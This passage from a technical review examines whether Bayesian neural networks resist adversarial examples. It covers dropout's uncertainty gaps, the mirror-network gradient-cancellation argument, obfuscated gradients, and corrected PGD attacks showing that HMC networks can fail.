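| HMC | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
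| HMC | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Gal and Smith concluded that the attack fails against HMC. The attack did only slightly better than noise, and the high entropy suggests that the HMC network assigned many of the changed labels with low confidence, so those inputs wouldn't count as adversarial under the theorem's definition. However, noise alone changed the HMC network's labels far more often than the ordinary network's, so the HMC network was also less stable.

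The attack was probably weak. It drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient step, to imitate an attack on an infinite ensemble. Drawing new networks helps avoid overfitting to a fixed sample of models, which happened in Bekasov and Murray's attack: the wrong-class probability fell from 0.558 to 0.205 when they drew new ones. But a single network's gradient is a noisy estimate of the ensemble's gradient. If most of each gradient is specific to one network, successive steps largely cancel and the attack does little better than noise, even if the averaged model has a weakness. MIM's momentum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

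Feng and colleagues consider it an evaluation error to compute the gradient on one randomly selected network. They instead average the predictions of ten networks before computing each gradient, and HMC networks collapsed under their attacks. The Manifold MNIST result is therefore only weak evidence that HMC satisfies the uncertainty condition.

### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Dropout clearly violates the uncertainty condition. Smith and Gal mapped mutual information, a measure of model uncertainty, over a two-dimensional latent space for MNIST and found regions far from the training data where dropout was still confident. Gal and Smith made the same map with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found no such regions.

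They also used the gaps to build an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the code space, queries the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the confident points that are farthest from any training image. The attack produced garbage images with confidence above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for FGM, but the sample was only 15 images.

Smith and Gal attributed the gaps to dropout's habit of settling on one cluster of similar networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that there is also a structural limit. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. If dropout acts on the hidden units, the variance of the output f at input x is

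Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + constant

where aᵢ(x) is the signal entering unit i, a linear function of x, and wᵢ is the unit's randomly dropped output weight. Each term in the sum is convex, so the variance is too. On a straight line between two inputs, it can never exceed the larger of its values at the ends. A dropout network that is sure about two clusters of data must therefore be sure about everything on the lines between them, however one trains it. HMC on the same kind of network became much less certain between the clusters.

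With two hidden layers, dropout can represent any continuous variance function, but Foong and colleagues found that training can still fail to reach a suitable one. Their proof that the variance is convex with one hidden layer explains false confidence between clusters of data, but not far outside the data, where a convex variance can grow.

As a remedy, both 2018 papers propose training several dropout networks from different random initializations and pooling their samples, in the hope that each network settles on a different cluster of weights. The pooled maps had fewer gaps. On MNIST, an ensemble of four reduced the success rate of the MIM attack from 0.37 to 0.26 at ε = 0.1, and from 0.91 to a still high 0.79 at ε = 0.175.

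On images of cats and dogs, Gal and Smith used a variant of VGG13, an older image classifier design, and an ensemble of five raised the AUC of MI from 0.63 to 0.77. The paper's text lists the attack as FGM but its table lists it as MIM, so it is unclear which was used. The experiment follows the set-up of the earlier ResNet-50 test. Feng and colleagues found errors in that test's code but did not re-examine this experiment. Smith and Gal caution that an ensemble approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many separate clusters of about equal weight and training reaches each about equally often.

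### Would exact inference be enough?

Gal and Smith conclude that BNNs mainly need better inference. This assumes that the exact posterior would be uncertain in the right places, which they expect because very wide BNNs behave like Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the correlation fades with distance, so the training data have no influence on distant inputs, and uncertainty there returns to its prior level. Gal and Smith acknowledge that with other kernels, uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all.

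D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show that this is a serious problem. In one of their examples, a model contains only two possible functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data identify the right one, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even with exact inference. They also computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks and found that common architectures gave uncertainty that did not follow the distribution of the data. HMC on networks of finite width gave similar results. Better inference would therefore remove the gaps that dropout introduces, but not those that come from the model.

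Adversarial examples can also fool Gaussian processes themselves. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Michael T. Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked Gaussian process classifiers trained on small tasks such as telling a 3 from an 8. They searched for the smallest change to an image that made the model at least 95% confident in the wrong class without raising its uncertainty above that of the original image. The attack fooled the classifier every time, although the confidence often stopped at about 94.8%. Many of the same images also fooled BNNs, often with low uncertainty. These classifiers evidently failed the theorem's uncertainty condition, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a model can resemble a Gaussian process without meeting that condition.

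Smith and Gal later worked on a model intended to meet the uncertainty condition without a posterior. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained one network to place each image near its class's centre in a learned feature space. Confidence falls with distance from the nearest centre, as in the RBF networks that Gal and Smith had listed as models that could satisfy their conditions.

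The weakness is that the network may map an unfamiliar image onto a centre. To discourage this, van Amersfoort and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input. With the penalty, the AUC for telling apart CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers rose from 0.861 to 0.927, and classification accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. They did not test the method against adversarial attacks.

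They explain the drawback with a toy problem in which the label depends on one feature and a second feature is irrelevant. If an input has a very abnormal value for the second feature, the model should ignore it when the feature is the temperature on a distant planet, but raise an alarm when it is a patient's blood test result. The training data are the same in both cases, so the model cannot learn from them which to do. Gal and Smith's theorem avoids this problem by taking the correct invariances as given.

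## Whether averaging over networks cancels the gradients that attacks use

An attacker who uses FGSM or PGD against a BNN has to combine the gradients of many sampled networks. Carbone and colleagues argued that these gradients cancel exactly in an idealised limit, so the attack has no direction to follow.

### The mirror-network argument

In this limit the training data are unlimited, the networks are infinitely wide and training runs to completion. Every sampled network then has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold, so the networks can differ only off it. The argument has three parts:

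1. Lemma 1 covers images around which the manifold fills the whole image space, so that every small enough change gives another valid image. The loss is zero at all of them, so the gradient is zero too. An attack can therefore succeed only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the image space, and any gradient there points straight off the manifold.
2. Lemma 2 takes a network whose gradient at some image is v, pointing off the manifold. Some other setting of the weights gives the same outputs on the manifold but the gradient −v at that image. To construct this mirror network, Carbone and colleagues add a small bump to the original function. The bump is zero on the manifold and has just the slope needed to reverse the gradient.
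3. Theorem 1 states that the average gradient over the posterior is zero at almost every point of the manifold. Mirror networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they are equally probable and their gradients cancel.

The theorem also assumes a smooth manifold and the exact posterior. Even under these assumptions, the third part doesn't follow from the other two. Lemma 2 provides at least one mirror for each network, but the gradients cancel only if the mirrors have as much total probability as the originals. If a thousand networks with gradient v shared a single mirror, the average would stay close to v. Bortolussi and colleagues later described this step of the 2020 paper as a conjecture.

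### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and the correct output is x₁. Each sampled network computes f = x₁ + w·x₂, where w is distributed symmetrically around zero with variance s², so the networks agree on the line and disagree off it. Each network with slope w has an equally likely mirror with slope −w, so the x₂ terms cancel and the average prediction is x₁. Changing x₂ can therefore fool any single network with nonzero w, but not the average.

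With a squared loss, one network's loss is w²·x₂² and the average loss is s²·x₂². The gradient of the average loss in the x₂ direction is 2s²·x₂, which is zero only on the line. Each network's own gradient, 2w²·x₂, is also zero on the line, so there is no gradient there for averaging to cancel. The same is true of any smooth loss that cannot go below zero, because a loss of zero is its minimum, where the gradient is zero. In the limit that Carbone and colleagues assume, the individual networks already have no loss gradient on the manifold.

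Averaging does make a difference when the fit is slightly wrong. If every output is too high by d, one network's loss is (d + w·x₂)², and its gradient on the line is 2dw. This is generally nonzero for a single network, but it averages to zero across networks because the distribution of w is symmetric around zero.

A zero gradient doesn't rule out adversarial examples, though. If every network also had the term −c·x₂², the gradient of the average prediction would still be zero on the line, but the prediction would fall by c·ε² when x₂ changed by ε. FGSM starts on the line, so it would have no direction to move in, but PGD with a random start would begin off the line, where the gradient is nonzero.

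### The proof through Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues proved the averaging step for Gaussian processes, which very wide BNNs approach, assuming the data lie in a flat (linear) subspace. Their theorem concerns the gradient of the output instead of the loss, which avoids the problem in the example. In that example, each network's output has a nonzero slope w in the x₂ direction, but these slopes average to zero.

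The average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training point xᵢ:

m(x) = Σ aᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

Take a kernel that depends on the dot product, k(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ), and a direction v perpendicular to the subspace. The slope of m in that direction is

Σ aᵢ · g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

Every training point lies in the subspace, so every v·xᵢ is zero and the slope is zero. Distance-based kernels give the same result. The proof works for any number of training points and extends to classification.

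Bortolussi and colleagues get from the output back to the loss with the chain rule, which makes each network's loss gradient its output gradient times a factor that depends on the output. The average of a product is not generally the product of the averages, but it is for the perpendicular part of this gradient, because at a point in the subspace the output and its perpendicular slope are independent. The perpendicular part of the loss gradient therefore also averages to zero.

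The flatness condition seriously restricts the theorem. A flat subspace that contains all the training images also contains every weighted sum of them, and most of those are not valid images. The theorem doesn't limit what an attacker can do inside that subspace. For MNIST, it covers changes to pixels that are blank in every digit, but few of the changes that would turn one digit into another. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately on curved manifolds too, because with many kernels, only nearby training points affect a prediction, but they did not prove this.

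They tested the result on data along the line x₁ = x₂. The table gives the output's average slope perpendicular to the line for HMC with a noise setting of 0.4 and for ordinary training.

| Hidden units | HMC | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line stayed near 1.2 for HMC, so the network had not become flat everywhere. Ordinary networks also improved with width, though their slopes remained much larger.

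### Attacks that did less damage than noise

Carbone and colleagues measured averaged gradients on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With 100 posterior samples, the entries of the averaged gradients were close to zero, and they shrank faster with HMC than with VI. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because averaging T independent random vectors shrinks the random part by a factor of about √T for any posterior. Carbone and colleagues also point out that FGSM uses only the signs of the entries, so a tiny gradient can still guide a successful attack.

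They therefore attacked 500 images with 15 steps of PGD, with ε at 0.1 and 250 posterior samples for each gradient. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
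| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Carbone and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. But the random changes show that the HMC network on MNIST misclassified at least 15% of the images somewhere within the permitted region, so its true robust accuracy can't be above 85%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that a single random guess was enough to find.

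Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had described this problem in 2018 as obfuscated gradients, where an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, even though the model is still vulnerable. Their warning signs include random search finding errors that a gradient attack misses, and a one-step attack doing more damage than an iterative one. The second sign appeared in three of the four rows. Carlini and others recommended similar checks in a 2019 guide to testing defences.

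Carbone and colleagues also compared accuracy with robustness across more than 1,000 networks, measuring robustness by how far FGSM moved the predicted probabilities. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. With HMC the more accurate networks were more robust, while with VI the relationship was unclear or negative. The study used a different ε for each training method, so the plots don't compare the methods under equally strong attacks. If the attack code was at fault, the HMC pattern could also be an artefact, because more accurate networks may produce more extreme scores and so more gradients that round to zero.

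Bortolussi and colleagues ran new attacks for the journal version, which went online in April 2024. They added an ordinary network for comparison and an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. The table gives the percentage of MNIST images on which each attack failed at ε = 0.1, with gradients averaged over 50 samples.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
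| Ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

These results are more credible than the earlier ones because PGD is now stronger than FGSM in every row and the ordinary network fails as expected. But the HMC network loses seven percentage points of clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.05, it resisted PGD on 63.9% of images, compared with 41.0% for the ordinary network.

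Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. It estimates the slope by querying the model at slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. ZOO was much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, and BNNs trained with HMC resisted it best. They report these results only as plots, again with a different ε for each training method. ZOO queries the averaged prediction, so it avoids errors in how an attacker combines gradients. It can still fail if the output is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the input have no measurable effect.

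### What the corrected attacks found

Feng and colleagues found three problems in the code for the 2020 experiments. One was the double softmax, which also affected the detection tests. Another was that the code averaged the networks' gradients, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Let pᵢ be the probability that network i gives to the correct class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the two calculations are

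- average of the gradients: −(1/T) Σ ∇pᵢ / pᵢ
- gradient of the loss of the average: −Σ ∇pᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Averaging the networks' cross-entropy gradients divides each ∇pᵢ by pᵢ, the probability that network i gives the correct class. If pᵢ is 0.9 for one network and 0.01 for another, the second counts 90 times as much for the same ∇pᵢ. The attack then concentrates on a network it has already fooled, even though lowering the average probability requires fooling the first. In the theorem's idealised limit, all the pᵢ are equal on the manifold, so the averaged gradient matches the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. In practice, the pᵢ differ between sampled networks.

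The remaining problem was numerical. The networks produced very large raw scores, and softmax turns a lead of 20 points into a probability of about 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. This happened for a large fraction of the images, so Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

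After these corrections, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.89% on clean images to 11.62% under FGSM and 2.19% under 40-step PGD. The VI network's accuracy fell from 97.35% to 51.45% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

Feng and colleagues compare these figures with the 96.0% and 97.0% that Carbone and colleagues reported, but Feng et al.'s appendix gives ε as 0.3, three times the original limit. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of fixing the code with the effect of a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues also report a cleaner comparison, using a BNN that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had trained with an extra penalty term to make it more robust. At ε = 0.16, correcting the attack lowered this network's accuracy from 44.23% to 24.04% under FGSM and from 11.38% to 4.22% under PGD.

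They also trained their own small convolutional networks and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD.

| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 |
| VI on weights | 99.21 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 |
| Function-space VI | 99.27 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 |
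| Ordinary network | 99.34 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 |

The ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN. The Fashion-MNIST column uses the same ε as the 2020 tests, where Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD. The networks are different, so the code may not explain the whole gap, but a BNN sampled by HMC clearly can fail at that ε. The MNIST results are inconsistent on the HMC network's clean accuracy, which an appendix puts at about 96%, not 99.26%.

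Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they say it does not seem to explain how real networks behave. Others had already reported negative results. Arno Blaas, in a 2021 Oxford thesis, compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, noted that attackers had succeeded against BNNs by estimating gradients from several posterior samples.

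The evidence is less decisive at smaller ε. Feng and colleagues found that robust accuracy there varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and that BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. They did not retest the HMC network from the journal version, which kept 86.4% accuracy at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. That network has a different architecture from the ones they tested and lower clean accuracy, so both sets of results could be correct. Feng and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or inference methods, and they leave open how robust larger HMC networks would be.

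Based on the mistakes they found, they recommend that testers target the loss of the average prediction, keep dropout on but normalisation layers fixed, and check that gradients never vanish during the attack. If the attack fails, testers should increase ε, because any classifier must break at some ε. If the model still holds up, they should attack a single network with weights sampled from the posterior, or a few fixed samples. They also recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, when PGD fails.

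### Training and certifying BNNs for robustness

If averaging alone doesn't protect a BNN, researchers can train it on attacked images, as Mądry and colleagues did with ordinary networks. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues did this in 2018 with Adv-BNN, but Roland Zimmermann showed a year later that its robustness fell considerably when the attack used gradients averaged over sampled networks. In 2022, Bao Gia Doan and colleagues found that such training can make the posterior collapse onto one group of similar networks. They added a term to the training objective to prevent this.

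Feng and colleagues object that these methods no longer approximate the posterior of the original model, because they replace the training data with attacked images. This matters more when the model's uncertainty has to be reliable than when only its predictions have to be robust. Feng and colleagues also note that the earlier work tested only accuracy.

Certification gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A common technique is interval bound propagation, which bounds the values each unit can take when the pixels vary within ε. If the correct class always has the highest score, no attack within that limit can succeed. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes a 2021 method that samples weights from a BNN and applies this technique to each resulting network during training. But certified guarantees cover much smaller changes than the usual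 test limits.

Matthew Wicker, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also worked on certifiable training for BNNs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and averaged gradients again in that work's attack code. With that code, HMC had a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, but they would expect about 6% after corrections. The errors affect the measured accuracy under attack, not the mathematical certificates.

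Researchers are increasingly designing attacks and defences specifically for Bayesian models. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) developed attacks that push a model's average prediction, its uncertainty or its whole predictive distribution towards a chosen target. The attacks need only samples from the model. The gradient for attacking the whole distribution is a ratio of two averages, much like the gradient of the loss of the average prediction above. Dividing estimates of these averages made from a few samples gives a biased result, so Arce and colleagues combine estimates from different sample sizes to remove the bias.

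As a defense, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds the attack into the loss that defines the posterior. This posterior was consistently more robust than the standard one, and the paper bounds its error on new data, though mainly for linear regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs with VI against simulated attackers. It compares these BNNs with an undefended BNN and with standard adversarial training, and its tests include Feng and colleagues' PGD+ attack.
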